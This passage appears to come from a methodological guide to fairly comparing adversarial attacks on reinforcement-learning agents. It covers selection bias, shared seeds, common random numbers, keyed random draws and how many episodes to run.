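The number of steps can also decide the ranking. Qiaoben and colleagues attacked an Atari agent that plays Qbert with their two-stage attack and with a critic attack, each in a one-step and a ten-step version. With one step, the two attacks left returns of 194 and 193. With ten steps, they left 14 and 158. An experimenter who tried only FGSM would have called them equal. (Each figure is an average of only five episodes, but the ten-step gap is large compared with the spread.)

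More steps do not always help, however. On SpaceInvaders, MAD lowered the return of another such agent to 80 with one step but only to 172 with ten. PGD is better at maximising its loss, but the loss is only a substitute for the return. Experimenters should therefore choose the number of steps by the return rather than the loss.

The strength of a critic-guided attack depends on how good the critic is. Nakanishi and colleagues attacked their PPO agents with PGD guided by a network that estimates the value of a state. That network was not a useful guide, and on Hopper the return under attack was 3,569, higher than the clean return of 3,018. Their soft actor-critic agents come with networks that estimate the value of each action, and PGD guided by those networks was among the most damaging attacks. It lowered the return of one HalfCheetah agent from 7,487 to 1,823, while the best of four kinds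 of learned attacker lowered it to 2,052.

Random noise at the same budget is a good check on a more elaborate baseline. In the 2021 experiments, the ordinary HalfCheetah agent scored 5,761 under the critic attack and 5,486 under random noise. When an attack that uses the victim's network does no more damage than noise, something is most likely wrong with the attack.

Equal tuning means each attacker gets the same number of configurations, tested on the same seeds for the same number of episodes. For the learned attacker, Zhang and colleagues searched over the learning rates of its two networks, from 0.3 to 3 times the rates used to train the victim. They also varied whether the rates declined during training and how much the training encouraged exploration. The matching search for MAD would cover the number of steps, the step size, the amount of noise and the number of restarts. If a simple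 attack stops improving after ten configurations, the experimenter can stop early and report that the attack levelled off, since further trials would only add noise.

### Restarts

A gradient search can get stuck because the loss may have several peaks within the budget, and PGD climbs whichever one is nearest to its starting point. Restarts run the search again from other random points and keep the best result.

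Ahmed checked how much the number of random starts matters. The main experiments used ten-step PGD with one random start. Ahmed repeated them with five starts and reported the lowest success rate among the five. The success rate is the share of agents that reach their goals, so a lower rate means a stronger attack.

| Policy under attack | Success at ε = 0.20 | Success at ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
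| Ordinary PPO | 72.5% | 42.5% |
| PPO trained under attack | 79.2% | 68.3% |
| The same, with an added smoothness term | 82.5% | 75.8% |

With five restarts, the policies' success fell by 3 to 8 percentage points compared with a single start, and the order of the three policies stayed the same. This is reassuring for Ahmed's comparison of victims, because every victim faced the same five restarts. In a comparison of attackers, however, an attacker given five restarts could gain an advantage of that size over one given a single start. Restarts also cannot make up for every weakness in an attack. One-step FGSM reduced the ordinary policy's success to 2.5% at ε = 0.20, far below its success under any PGD attack.

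It is also unclear how much of the 3 to 8 points came from a stronger attack. Each success rate is based on 30 episodes with four agents each, or 120 agents in all. If agents succeeded independently, a rate near 75% would have a standard error of about 4 points, and the lowest of five such rates would average 4 or 5 points below the true rate even if restarts did not strengthen the attack. The true effect of chance is probably smaller, since all five restarts used the same maps and starting positions. But agents on the same map also block each other, so their successes are not independent.

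This problem arises because the check picks the lowest score after the episodes are over. The attacker can instead restart within each step, running PGD from five starting points on the current observation and sending the victim only the perturbation with the highest loss. This selection doesn't use the return, so the measured return is an unbiased estimate for an attacker that uses five restarts. The attacker computes five times as many gradients per step, which the report should state.

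### Why one training run is not the method

Each training run of a learned attacker produces a different attacker, so a single run only supports a claim about the attacker it produced. A claim about the training method needs several runs and a rule for summarising their results.

The rule can decide the winner. Suppose two methods each produce five attackers, and the victim's true expected return under each is as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

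| Method | Return under each of five trained attackers | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400, 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 | 1,000 | 400 |
| B | 700, 750, 800, 850, 900 | 800 | 700 |

B is stronger by median return, but A is stronger by lowest return. If someone trained each method once, B would look stronger in 19 of the 25 possible pairings, A would look stronger in five, and one would be a tie. So B is the better choice for someone who can train only once, while A is better for someone who can train many times and wants the most damaging attacker.

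Qiaoben and colleagues train five deceptive policies and use the one with the median reward to reduce the variance of their results. This supports the claim that a user who trains the attack once should expect a result close to the reported figure. The median does not show how far the other four runs were from it, so a paper making such a comparison should report all five.

Zhang and colleagues take the lowest return among 100 to 200 trained attackers. This suits their purpose of finding out how badly a policy can fail, because the lowest return gives the tightest bound on the worst case. As a comparison of methods, it shows only how much damage the learned attack does after a search of this size. Even that search did not always find the strongest attacker. In five of the 28 combinations of task and training method in the paper's full results, Robust Sarsa, with 30 versions, left a lower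 return than the learned attacker.

Nakanishi and colleagues also report the worst result over their trained attackers, but they trained about 70 attackers with PPO, using different seeds and settings, and only four with soft actor-critic. This difference makes it unfair to compare the two kinds of attacker using their results. Their paper is about comparing victims, and that comparison is fair because they kept these numbers the same for every victim.

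In their results, the best PPO-trained attacker of the 2021 design reduced the PPO agent's return on Hopper to 871, while the best one trained with soft actor-critic reduced it to 2,828. PPO may train better attackers, or it may have led because it had 70 attempts and soft actor-critic had four. On HalfCheetah, the soft actor-critic attacker did more damage to the PPO agent, leaving a return of −128, compared with −61 for the PPO-trained attacker. Its smaller search can't explain that lead, so the HalfCheetah result is easier to interpret, even though the gap is much smaller.

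An experimenter with enough runs doesn't have to choose a single rule. With 20 trained attackers, they can find the lowest return in every possible group of a given size, average those values, and plot the average against group size. The left end of the curve applies to a user with one run, and the right end to a user with many. The curves for two methods like A and B above would cross.

### Why the lowest of many measured returns is too low

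The invented example used true expected returns. Real experiments provide only measured averages, and picking the attacker with the lowest average favours lucky attackers as well as strong ones.

Suppose an experimenter tries 20 variants of an attack that are all equally strong. Each variant's average return has a standard error of 50, and the errors are independent and roughly normal. The lowest of 20 such values lies on average 1.87 standard errors below the true mean:

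1.87 × 50 ≈ 93 points

The selected variant therefore looks about 93 points stronger than it is. Any one variant has a 3% chance of scoring at least 93 points too low, but with 20 variants there is a 47% chance that at least one will. If the baseline is equally strong but the experimenter ran it only once, the new attack will appear to beat it by 93 points on average.

The bias grows slowly with the number of variants, from 58 points for five to 119 for 70 and 137 for 200. So whether there was a search at all matters much more than whether a large search was made somewhat larger.

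Variants usually do differ in strength, which reduces the bias. Suppose the true returns of the 20 variants are also roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 100, and each measurement still has a standard error of 50. The measured averages then have a standard deviation of √(100² + 50²), or about 112, and the lowest will be about 1.87 × 112 ≈ 209 points below the average variant. Real differences in strength account for 100²/(100² + 50²), or 80%, of this gap. The selected variant is therefore about 167 points stronger than the average one, and the reported figure overstates the gain from tuning by the remaining 42 points, which are due to luck.

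The same arithmetic helps in reading published results. On Ant, Zhang and colleagues' learned attacker reduced the ordinary PPO agent's return to −872, with a standard deviation of 436 over 50 episodes. The standard error is about 62, so even if all 200 attackers had been equally strong, the lowest measured return would have been only about 170 points too low. Robust Sarsa reduced the return to 268, and selection cannot account for the 1,140-point gap between the two attacks.

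The result is less certain for a Hopper agent that had been trained to resist attacks. The learned attacker reduced the agent's average score to 1,076, only 54 points lower than Robust Sarsa's 1,130. But the standard deviation for the learned attacker was 791, so the standard error was about 112. If 100 equally strong attackers all had that standard error, the lowest of their measured averages would be about 280 points below the true average by chance. The paper does not mention running the selected attacker again on new seeds, so luck could explain the whole lead.

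The bias also matters in safety tests. If the lowest measured return is below the true return of the attacker that produced it, as it may be, the experimenter will claim a tighter upper bound on the victim's worst-case return than the evidence supports.

### Development seeds and test seeds

Running all variants on the same environment seeds reduces the bias. Some seeds start the victim in an easy position and others in a hard one. If every variant gets the same seeds, an unusually hard set lowers all of their averages together without favoring any of them. Only the error specific to each variant then affects which one is chosen.

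The reduction depends on the correlation ρ between the returns of two variants on the same seed. If ρ is the same for every pair of variants, the part of the standard error that matters for selection is 50 × √(1 − ρ), and the bias is also multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

| Number of equally strong variants | Bias with separate seeds (ρ = 0) | Shared seeds, ρ = 0.5 | Shared seeds, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
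| 5 | 58 | 41 | 18 |
| 20 | 93 | 66 | 30 |
| 70 | 119 | 84 | 38 |
| 200 | 137 | 97 | 43 |

Sharing seeds rarely removes the bias, because ρ is below 1 whenever variants cause the victim to follow different trajectories. If episodes diverge so quickly that the starting position hardly matters, ρ is close to zero and sharing seeds barely reduces the bias.

Fresh seeds remove the bias. The experimenter does all tuning and selection on one list, the *development seeds*, then runs the one selected version of each attacker on a second list, the *test seeds*. Only the returns on the test seeds go into the comparison. The selected variant's good luck on the development seeds doesn't carry over to the test seeds. In the example with 20 equally strong variants, the selected one's average return on the development seeds is expected to be about 93 points too low, but its expected error on the test seeds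 is zero. When variants differ in strength, the selected one may not be the strongest, but its average return on the test seeds is still an unbiased estimate of its strength.

Searching over 20 variants with 50 episodes each takes 1,000 episodes, while the final test of the best variant and a baseline on 200 test seeds takes only 400 more. The experimenter can also drop the weakest variants after a few development episodes and use the episodes saved to test the remaining variants further.

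Ahmed applies the same separation to victims. Training, validation and reporting use three separate pools of seeds. During training, the code regularly tests the current policy under FGSM and PGD at two budgets, with eight episodes for each combination. It keeps the policy with the highest average success. Eight episodes give a noisy score, so the chosen policy's validation score is probably too high. The reported results come from seeds that weren't used to choose the policy.

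Selection for attackers includes searching over settings, keeping the best checkpoint from a training run, and stopping training when the victim's return happens to be low. A learned attacker should not train on the test seeds either, since in a simulator with few starting states it could learn what works from those particular positions. The test also needs new seeds for the attacker's own random numbers if the experimenter selected them during development, for example by picking the luckiest noise seed for PGD.

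The baseline has to go through the same process, with its own tuning on the development seeds and one run on the test seeds. The experimenter should also fix the number of test episodes beforehand. If the experimenter goes back to tuning after a disappointing result, the old test seeds become development seeds, and the next comparison needs new test seeds.

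## Running every attacker on the same seeds

In the final test, every attacker should run on the same list of test seeds. As in tuning, a hard seed then usually lowers every attacker's return, so the differences between attackers hardly change. Simulation researchers call this method *common random numbers*. *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers* (Glasserman and Yao, 1992) describes it as probably the most widely used way to make simulated comparisons more efficient.

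Five invented episodes per attacker show the effect:

| Seed | Return under A | Return under B | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 600 | −200 |
| 2 | 1,900 | 2,000 | −100 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 1,350 | −250 |
| 4 | 700 | 850 | −150 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 1,700 | −200 |
| Mean | 1,120 | 1,300 | −180 |
| Standard deviation | 602 | 580 | 57 |

The returns under each attacker vary by at least 1,400 points across seeds, but the differences between the attackers on the same seed all lie between −250 and −100. The mean difference has a standard error of 57/√5, or about 25 points, so A's lead of 180 is clear. Without the seeds to pair the returns, the standard error would be 374, too large to tell which attacker is stronger.

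### The variance of a paired difference

Let σA and σB be the standard deviations of single-episode returns under the two attackers, and let ρ again be the correlation between the two returns on the same seed. The paired difference on one seed has variance σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB, where the last term is twice the covariance of the two returns. Averaging over n independent seeds divides the variance by n:

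Var(mean paired difference) = (σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB) / n

With separate seeds, the covariance between the two attackers' results is zero, so the variance of the estimated difference is (σA² + σB²)/n. Sharing seeds changes the precision of the estimate but not its expected value.

Suppose both standard deviations are 600 and each attacker runs for 50 episodes. With separate seeds, the standard error of the difference is 600 × √(2/50) = 120 points. With shared seeds and ρ = 0.8, it is 600 × √(2 × 0.2/50), or about 54.

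When the two standard deviations are equal, the variance of the estimated difference simplifies to 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. Running both attackers on n shared seeds therefore gives the same precision as running each on n/(1 − ρ) separate seeds. That is 5 times as many seeds at ρ = 0.8, but only 1.11 times as many at ρ = 0.1.

| Correlation ρ | Standard error with 50 shared seeds | Episodes per attacker for the same precision with separate seeds |
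|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 54 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 114 | 56 |
| 0 | 120 | 50 |
| −0.3 | 137 | 38 |

The experimenter doesn't need to know ρ to use this method. Subtracting the returns seed by seed, taking the standard deviation of the differences and dividing by √n gives a valid standard error whether ρ is positive, zero or negative. The formula for separate seeds assumes ρ is zero, so it would give 120 both at ρ = 0.8, where the true figure is 54, and at ρ = −0.3, where it is 137. Results files should list the return for every seed, because readers can't calculate the paired standard error from means and standard deviations without the correlation.

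Sharing seeds does not make the estimate of each attacker's own mean more precise. As Glasserman and Yao explain, the variance of each system's result depends only on that system, and the experimenter controls only the covariance. In the example, each attacker's mean return still has a standard error of 600/√50, or 85 points. If the 50 seeds happen to be hard, both means will be too low by similar amounts. The difference between them is then accurate, but the upper bound on the victim's worst-case return is as uncertain as it would be with separate seeds.

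Sharing seeds makes an average across attackers less precise. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026), a study of shared randomness in training language-model agents, gives the standard formula: k results with correlation ρ are as informative about their common mean as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Four attackers on 50 shared seeds produce 200 episodes, but at ρ = 0.8 these are equivalent to only about 59 independent episodes for estimating the victim's average return under attack. An experimenter who wants that average should use separate seeds for each attacker.

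Three or more attackers can all run on the same list of seeds. Running the policy on those seeds without an attacker as well shows how much damage each attacker does. The correlation between results can differ from one pair of attackers to another. *Using Common Random Numbers for Indifference-Zone Selection and Multiple Comparisons in Simulation* (1995) gives two procedures for choosing the best of several systems from such data, one of which is guaranteed to be conservative.

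### Paired seeds in an economic simulator

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the gain in TaxAI, a simulated economy in which a government and 100 households learn by reinforcement learning. Sharma compared governments that could pay every household a basic income with governments that could not. Each government learned to raise output per head (GDP), reduce inequality, or do both. For each objective, Sharma ran both kinds of government on the same 22 seeds.

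Results under the two kinds of government were strongly correlated. For GDP per head, ρ was 0.917, 0.993 and 0.951 under the output, combined and inequality objectives. For wealth inequality, it was 0.681, 0.963 and 0.910. Sharma then calculated 95% confidence intervals for the effect of the basic income, once from the paired differences and once as if the 44 runs had been independent. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The table gives the results for the combined objective, with inequality measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount.

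| Outcome | Estimated effect | Interval, paired | Interval, treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth Gini | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Income Gini | −0.022 | −0.044 to −0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| Taxes as a share of GDP | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |
| GDP per head (in units of 10⁵) | −0.942 | −3.142 to 1.257 | −23.051 to 21.165 |

The intervals for the first three effects exclude zero only in the paired analysis, and the interval for income inequality does so by a margin too small to show at the table's precision. Pairing made the interval for GDP ten times narrower, but it still included zero.

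Both columns of intervals use the same 44 runs, so the estimated effects are identical. The comparison shows how much precision an analyst loses by ignoring the pairing in these runs. Sharma did not run a second experiment with separate seeds. The intervals agree with the formula, which predicts that pairing narrows an interval by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ) if the standard deviations are equal. For the lowest correlation, 0.681, the predicted factor is 1.8 and the observed factor is 1.7. For the highest, 0.993, the predicted factor is 12 and the observed factor is 10.

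Comparisons of attackers will probably show lower correlations than this, because Sharma's seeds also control training. Each seed fixes the networks' initial weights and the course of learning, as well as the events in the economy. Sharma suggests that learning settles into one of a few fiscal regimes, and that the seed largely determines which one, with or without a basic income. This is supported by the typical difference in GDP between the two governments on the same seed, which was only 6% to 15% of the variation across seeds. With a frozen victim, the seed controls only the starting state and the random events that follow, so two runs on the same seed have less in common.

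### When sharing gains little

The formula applies whatever the source of the correlation, but the largest possible gain depends on the two standard deviations. Suppose attacker A drives nearly every episode to the lowest possible return, so that σA is 100, while σB is 800. With separate seeds, the variance of a difference is 100² + 800² = 650,000. Even a perfect correlation would lower it only to (800 − 100)² = 490,000, a gain of 1.33, whereas 1/(1 − ρ) grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. If A drives every return to exactly the same value, the covariance is zero and sharing seeds does not reduce the variance. The same happens at the top of the scale. Random noise left the pendulum policy at 1,000, so there was no variation for a second attacker's returns to correlate with. A gap between an attacker that always succeeds and one that often fails is usually large enough to see without pairing.

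Sharing seeds also gains little when the two trajectories diverge early. A walking robot may start from the same position under two attackers but stumble in different directions at the third step. If its return depends mostly on the next 900 steps, the shared start explains little of the variation in return, and ρ is near zero. A late attack preserves more of the correlation. In the Atari experiments by Fujimoto and colleagues, the attack began halfway through the episode, so the first halves of two runs on one seed were identical. If the two halves of an episode contributed equal and independent variance, ρ would be 0.5 even if the second halves had nothing in common.

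A negative ρ makes shared seeds worse than separate ones. For example, one attacker might push a robot on a narrow platform to the left, while another pushes it to the right. A start near the left edge then gives a low return under the first attacker and a high return under the second, so the difference between their returns varies more than it would with separate seeds. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* (Wright and Ramsay, 1979) reports the same effect in simulations of a typical inventory model, where shared random numbers produced a negative correlation and increased the variance.

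Glasserman and Yao identify two conditions that favour the method. Both systems should respond in the same direction to a change in the random inputs, and similar inputs should produce similar outputs. If both returns rise whenever any random number rises, their covariance can't be negative. Few attacked robots meet this condition exactly, but an experimenter can check whether seeds that give high returns under one attacker tend to give high returns under the other.

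The experimenter can estimate ρ from the development seeds without running more episodes, since every attacker has already run on them. With 50 seeds, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.14 when the true value is near zero and 0.05 when it is 0.8. Sharing seeds is still worthwhile if the estimate is only 0.1, because it takes no more episodes than using separate seeds and prevents anyone from choosing favourable seeds for one attacker. Only a clearly negative correlation justifies separate lists, and the experimenter should make that choice before running the test seeds.

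### How runs with the same seed lose their alignment

A low correlation can also come from how the program uses random numbers. A seed fixes the sequence of numbers a generator produces, but not what the simulator uses each number for. If an attack changes an action, the simulator may make an extra draw, which shifts its later draws. This can happen even if the attack itself takes no numbers from the simulator's generator.

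A simulated robot crosses a windy yard. At each step the simulator draws a number between 0 and 1 for the wind, and if it is below 0.10, a gust knocks the robot over and ends the episode. If the robot hits an obstacle, the simulator draws another number to decide how far it bounces. Both attackers run on the same seed, and the generator's first three numbers are 0.62, 0.08 and 0.91.

1. At step 1 both runs use 0.62 for the wind, and the robot stays up.
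2. Attacker A's false observation changes the robot's action and steers it into an obstacle. Under attacker B the robot misses the obstacle.
3. The simulator uses 0.08 for the bounce in A's run. It makes no such draw in B's run.
4. At step 2 the wind in A's run is 0.91, so the robot stays up. In B's run it is 0.08, and the robot falls.

B's run ends early because the robot did not hit an obstacle, so the unlucky random number went to the wind. Attacker B had nothing to do with it. If the robot had survived, the wind in the two runs would have stayed offset by one random number for the rest of the episode, even if the robot had returned to the same path.

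Buffalo and colleagues show the same fault in a small infection model. When person 1 catches the disease, the program draws an incubation time, so person 2's infection depends on the third random number instead of the second. This creates a causal link between two people who never affect each other in the model. Buffalo and colleagues stress that the results within one scenario remain valid. Over many seeds, each attacker's robot still meets gusts from the intended distribution, so both mean returns remain unbiased. But the runs are no longer correlated, so sharing seeds no longer helps. They add that the covariance may even become negative.

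Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, measured how much precision is lost when two runs share a seed but their random draws fall out of alignment. They simulated populations person by person, with and without a health intervention, using the same seeds for both. In one version, a single central generator produced all the draws. In the other, every draw for a given person, decision and time step was the same in both runs. One model followed 100,000 people and a treatment that prevents deaths from bleeding after childbirth. With the central generator, the correlation between treated and untreated runs began to fall as soon as the first draw differed. When 10% of mothers received the treatment, aligning the draws made the standard error of the difference in deaths 6.2 times smaller, equivalent to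 running 38 times as many simulations. When 90% received it, the standard error was only 1.75 times smaller, equivalent to running three times as many.

Alignment also helped less in their longer simulations. In a model of HIV prevention, it reduced the number of simulations needed to estimate infections averted by a factor of 24 after 5 years, 2.3 after 20 years and 1.4 after 50 years. By then, the intervention had affected most of the simulated people, so the two histories differed substantially. If attacks behave in the same way, alignment will help most with short episodes and attackers of similar strength, and little when one attacker changes almost everything the victim does. Comparisons between similar attackers also need the most precision.

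This problem doesn't arise if a simulator draws random numbers only for the starting state. Two runs also stay aligned, for as long as both last, if the simulator makes the same number of draws at every step whatever the agent does. Even then, the experimenter has to set the seed at the start of every episode. If the program sets it only once for 50 consecutive episodes, an attacker that ends the first episode early changes the starting state of the second. *An agent-based model of COVID-19 in the food industry* (2025) similarly resets the generator before each of the 12 infection-control measures it compares, and keeps the generator's state identical at all corresponding points of the runs.

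### Separate generators for the environment, policy and attacker

The simplest remedy is to give each source of randomness its own generator and to derive all of their seeds from the seed of the episode:

```
env_rng      = Generator(hash(seed, "environment"))
policy_rng   = Generator(hash(seed, "policy"))
attacker_rng = Generator(hash(seed, "attacker"))
```

Giving the attacker its own random number generator stops its draws from shifting the environment's. With a shared generator, the shift would depend on the attacker, because PGD with five random starts on an observation of 111 numbers uses 555 random numbers per step, while FGSM uses none. Running a placebo attack with a budget of zero catches a shared generator, but it can't catch the collision problem, because the victim never takes a different action.

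A separate generator for the policy matters if the victim samples its actions. The program should draw exactly one number per step and use it the same way under every attacker. Suppose the victim can go left, stay or go right, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 under A's false observation and 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 under B's. The program lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the action whose stretch contains the random number. With a common number, the two runs choose different actions only if the number falls between 0.45 and 0.50, so they agree 95% of the time. With independent numbers, they would agree 37% of the time. This method is called inversion, and Glasserman and Yao show that, when it uses a common number, no other way of drawing two random quantities gives them a higher covariance.

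The attackers' own random numbers don't need to match, since one attacker may use them for noise and another for the starting points of a search. Each attacker's seed only needs to be recorded so that someone else can repeat the run.

Wright and Ramsay's experiments support going further and giving each random input its own generator, which usually, but not always, reduced the variance most. In the windy yard, the wind and the bounces would have separate generators, so a collision would no longer affect the wind. But the random numbers for the bounces could still become misaligned between runs. If the robot hits one obstacle under B and two under A, a later collision with the same obstacle uses the second number under B and the third under A. Klein and colleagues limit such shifts by resetting every generator at each time step to a position that depends only on the seed and the step. An extra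 draw can then affect only the step in which it occurs.

### Draws keyed to events

Buffalo and colleagues remove the dependence on order altogether. Their program calculates each random number directly from the seed and a label for the event, using what is called a counter-based generator. Such a generator has no memory. The same seed and label always give the same number, however many numbers the program has already drawn. For the windy yard, the change looks like this:

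```
# One generator: a collision shifts all later wind
rng = Generator(seed)
for t in 1..T:
    wind = rng.next()
    ...
    if collision:
        bounce = rng.next()

# Keyed draws: a collision shifts nothing
for t in 1..T:
    wind = keyed(seed, "wind", t)
    ...
    if collision:
        bounce = keyed(seed, "bounce", t)
```

In B's run, the program never generates the bounce at step 1, but the wind at step 2 still has the same value in both runs. The distribution of episodes under each attacker doesn't change, so the victim still faces the task it trained on. Speed is rarely an obstacle. In the benchmarks that Buffalo and colleagues cite, a common counter-based generator called Philox was about half as fast as the widely used Mersenne Twister, and another, Threefry, was about 5% faster than the Twister. Calculating complicated labels adds some time.

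Choosing the labels takes most of the effort. They must distinguish different events. If the label for the wind leaves out the step t, the wind has the same value throughout the episode. They must also leave out anything an attack can change without changing the event. If the label included the robot's return so far, the wind would differ between runs as soon as the returns did. If the robot's position affects how hard the wind hits it, the simulator should calculate that effect from the position and the keyed number.

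Numbering objects in order of appearance causes a subtler error. In a game where opponents enter one after another, an attack that delays the victim in destroying one opponent may change the numbers of all later opponents. Buffalo and colleagues solve the corresponding problem for births in a population by deriving each child's identifier from its parent's identifier and its birth order among its siblings.

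Sometimes the right label depends on what the experimenter counts as the same event. Suppose the yard has slippery patches. If the ice is a fixed feature of the ground, the label should name the patch, so that the robot meets the same ice there whether it arrives at step 40 or step 70. If the ice comes from a passing shower, the label should name the step. Neither choice changes an attacker's expected return if it matches the simulator's rules, but the two choices hold different things fixed between runs. Buffalo and colleagues argue that no program can make this choice automatically.

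The main drawback of keyed draws is that they require rewriting the simulator. Klein and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method, and the rewrite is impossible if the experimenter can't change the simulator's code. So it helps to find out how much of the variation in returns comes from the environment before starting the rewrite.

### Measuring the environment's share of the variance

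Sakib provides a way to measure how much of the variation in results comes from the environment. A *schedule* is the full set of random draws available to the environment in one episode. Sakib takes one frozen policy and one task, draws eight schedules, and runs the policy eight times on each with fresh action sampling. Differences between runs on the same schedule come from the policy's sampling. If the schedules' average results differ by more than this sampling can explain, the extra variation comes from the environment.

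The calculation uses two quantities. The within-row mean square, W, is the average of the eight variances inside the rows. The between-row mean square, B, is eight times the variance of the row averages. Then

environment's variance = max(0, (B − W)/8)

λ = environment's variance / (environment's variance + W)

Sakib calls λ the "luck share". Suppose returns within a row have a standard deviation of 300, and the row averages have a standard deviation of 530. W is then 90,000 and B is about 2,250,000, so the environment's variance is about 270,000 and λ is 0.75. When two runs of the same policy share a schedule but not their action sampling, their returns have correlation λ. Sharing schedules therefore gives as precise a comparison as 1/(1 − λ) times as many separate runs, which is four times as many in this example.

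For two attackers, λ sets a ceiling on the correlation. The experimenter fills one table per attacker, using the same eight schedules. If the attackers' runs share only the schedule, then

ρ = c × √(λA × λB)

where c is the correlation between the expected returns that the two attackers leave on each schedule. Since c is at most 1, shares of 0.75 under A and 0.30 under B mean that ρ can't exceed 0.47, and sharing can't be worth more than 1.9 times as many separate seeds if the standard deviations are equal. Using common numbers for action sampling as well may raise ρ above this ceiling.

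The estimate is rough because a variance based on eight row averages has a relative standard error of about 50%, so Sakib averages λ over 16 tasks. The formula also replaces negative estimates with zero, which raises the average. In tables of this size, λ comes out at about 0.03 even if the environment has no effect.

In Sakib's experiments, a language model handled simulated customer requests with software tools, and a quarter of the eligible tool calls were subject to faults. Before training, λ, the environment's share, was between 0.33 and 0.38, so runs on a shared schedule were worth about 1.5 times as many separate runs. After training, λ was between 0.44 and 0.53. It changed with the policy even though the fault rate stayed the same, so a value measured on one victim doesn't carry over to another.

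If the victim acts greedily and the attacker uses no random numbers, the eight runs in each row are identical and λ is 1. The ceiling is then uninformative, and the experimenter should estimate ρ directly from paired returns on the development seeds.

λ can be low even when the environment matters. If the simulator assigns random numbers in order, runs in the same row lose alignment as soon as the policy's actions differ, and the environment's influence shows up as variation within the row. The first version of Sakib's simulator assigned faults by call number, and λ was only 0.03, no more than the formula gives when there is no effect. The final version keyed each fault to the tool, the item it acted on and how often that combination had occurred, so rewording a request no longer changed whether the call failed. λ rose to between 0.33 and 0.38, but the keys may explain only part of the rise,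 because Sakib also added a new type of fault and replaced tasks that were unsuitable for the test.

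## How many episodes to run and how to report the difference

Sharing seeds makes a comparison more precise, but the experimenter still has to choose how many seeds to use and tell readers how far off the measured difference could be. Most published advice on these questions concerns training runs, where each data point is a newly trained agent. The same statistics apply when each data point is an episode of a frozen victim, and an episode takes far less compute than a training run.

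### Standard deviation and standard error

Suppose a paper reports returns of 1,400 ± 600 under attacker A and 1,700 ± 600 under attacker B, from 100 episodes each on separate seeds, where 600 is the standard deviation across episodes. Each mean has a standard error of 600/√100 = 60, and the difference between the means has a standard error of about 85. The gap of 300 is therefore about 3.5 standard errors. If the attackers were equally strong, a gap at least this large would occur in about one in 2,500 experiments. Many readers would mistake the 600 for the uncertainty of the mean, see that 800 to 2,000 overlaps with 1,100 to 2,300, and conclude that the attackers are about equally strong.

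Running more episodes shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation about where it was:

| Episodes | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 190 | ± 429 |
| 50 | 600 | 85 | ± 171 |
| 200 | 600 | 42 | ± 84 |

The last column is the standard error times a multiplier from Student's t-distribution, which accounts for estimating the standard deviation from the same episodes. The multiplier is 2.26 for 10 episodes and approaches 1.96 as the number of episodes grows.

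*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) gives 95% intervals for this reason, and notes that a paper may report both figures because they answer different questions. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) advise against reporting a bare standard error. It amounts to a confidence interval of about 68% in large samples, so a reader who takes it for a 95% interval will think the result twice as precise as it is. For readers who care about single results, they suggest a tolerance interval, a range wide enough to contain a stated share of future results, such as 90%.

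Separate intervals for A and B are also a poor way to judge the difference between them. If the two means have the same standard error and come from separate seeds, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the means exceeds 3.9 times that standard error, whereas the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap exceeds 2.8 times. If A and B share seeds and their results are positively correlated, an even smaller gap is enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* therefore recommends computing the interval for the difference whenever the separate intervals overlap (Agarwal, Schwarzer et al., 2021).

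### Working out the number of seeds

The experimenter first runs both attackers on the same pilot seeds and computes σ_D, the standard deviation of the paired differences in return. The development seeds usually provide σ_D without any extra episodes. The experimenter then chooses Δ, the smallest difference in return that would matter. Δ should be based on the purpose of the comparison, because the difference measured in a small pilot is mostly noise.

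The usual test reports a difference when the mean paired difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the attackers are equally strong, this happens in 5% of experiments. The *power* of the test is the chance that it detects a true difference of Δ. For a power of 80%, Δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, so

Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ_D / √n

n = 7.85 × σ_D² / Δ²

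If returns have a standard deviation of 600 under each attacker and a correlation of ρ between attackers on the same seed, then σ_D² is 2 × 600² × (1 − ρ). For a Δ of 100, the formula gives about 565 seeds at ρ = 0 and 113 at ρ = 0.8. Each seed takes two episodes, one per attacker.

| Smallest difference that matters | Seeds at ρ = 0 | Seeds at ρ = 0.5 | Seeds at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,261 | 1,130 | 452 |
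| 100 | 565 | 283 | 113 |
| 200 | 141 | 71 | 28 |

Halving Δ quadruples the number of seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) does the same calculation for training runs whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs of each configuration, and detecting a 2-point gain takes 99, which few researchers have the resources to run. With a frozen victim in a fast simulator, running several hundred episodes is usually feasible.

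With too few seeds, a test often misses a real difference and exaggerates the ones it detects. With 50 seeds and ρ = 0, the standard error is 120, so the test detects a true difference of 100 only 13% of the time. When it does, the measured difference is at least 235, because nothing smaller passes the threshold. If papers report only the differences they detect, the published estimates will also be too large.

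Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, apply the procedure to two versions of a training algorithm on HalfCheetah. Five runs of each gave means of 3,523 and 4,905 and a p-value of 0.1. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good. They calculated that five runs per version would miss a true difference of this size 51% of the time, and ten runs 19% of the time. They then ran ten of each, and the p-value fell to 0.0037.

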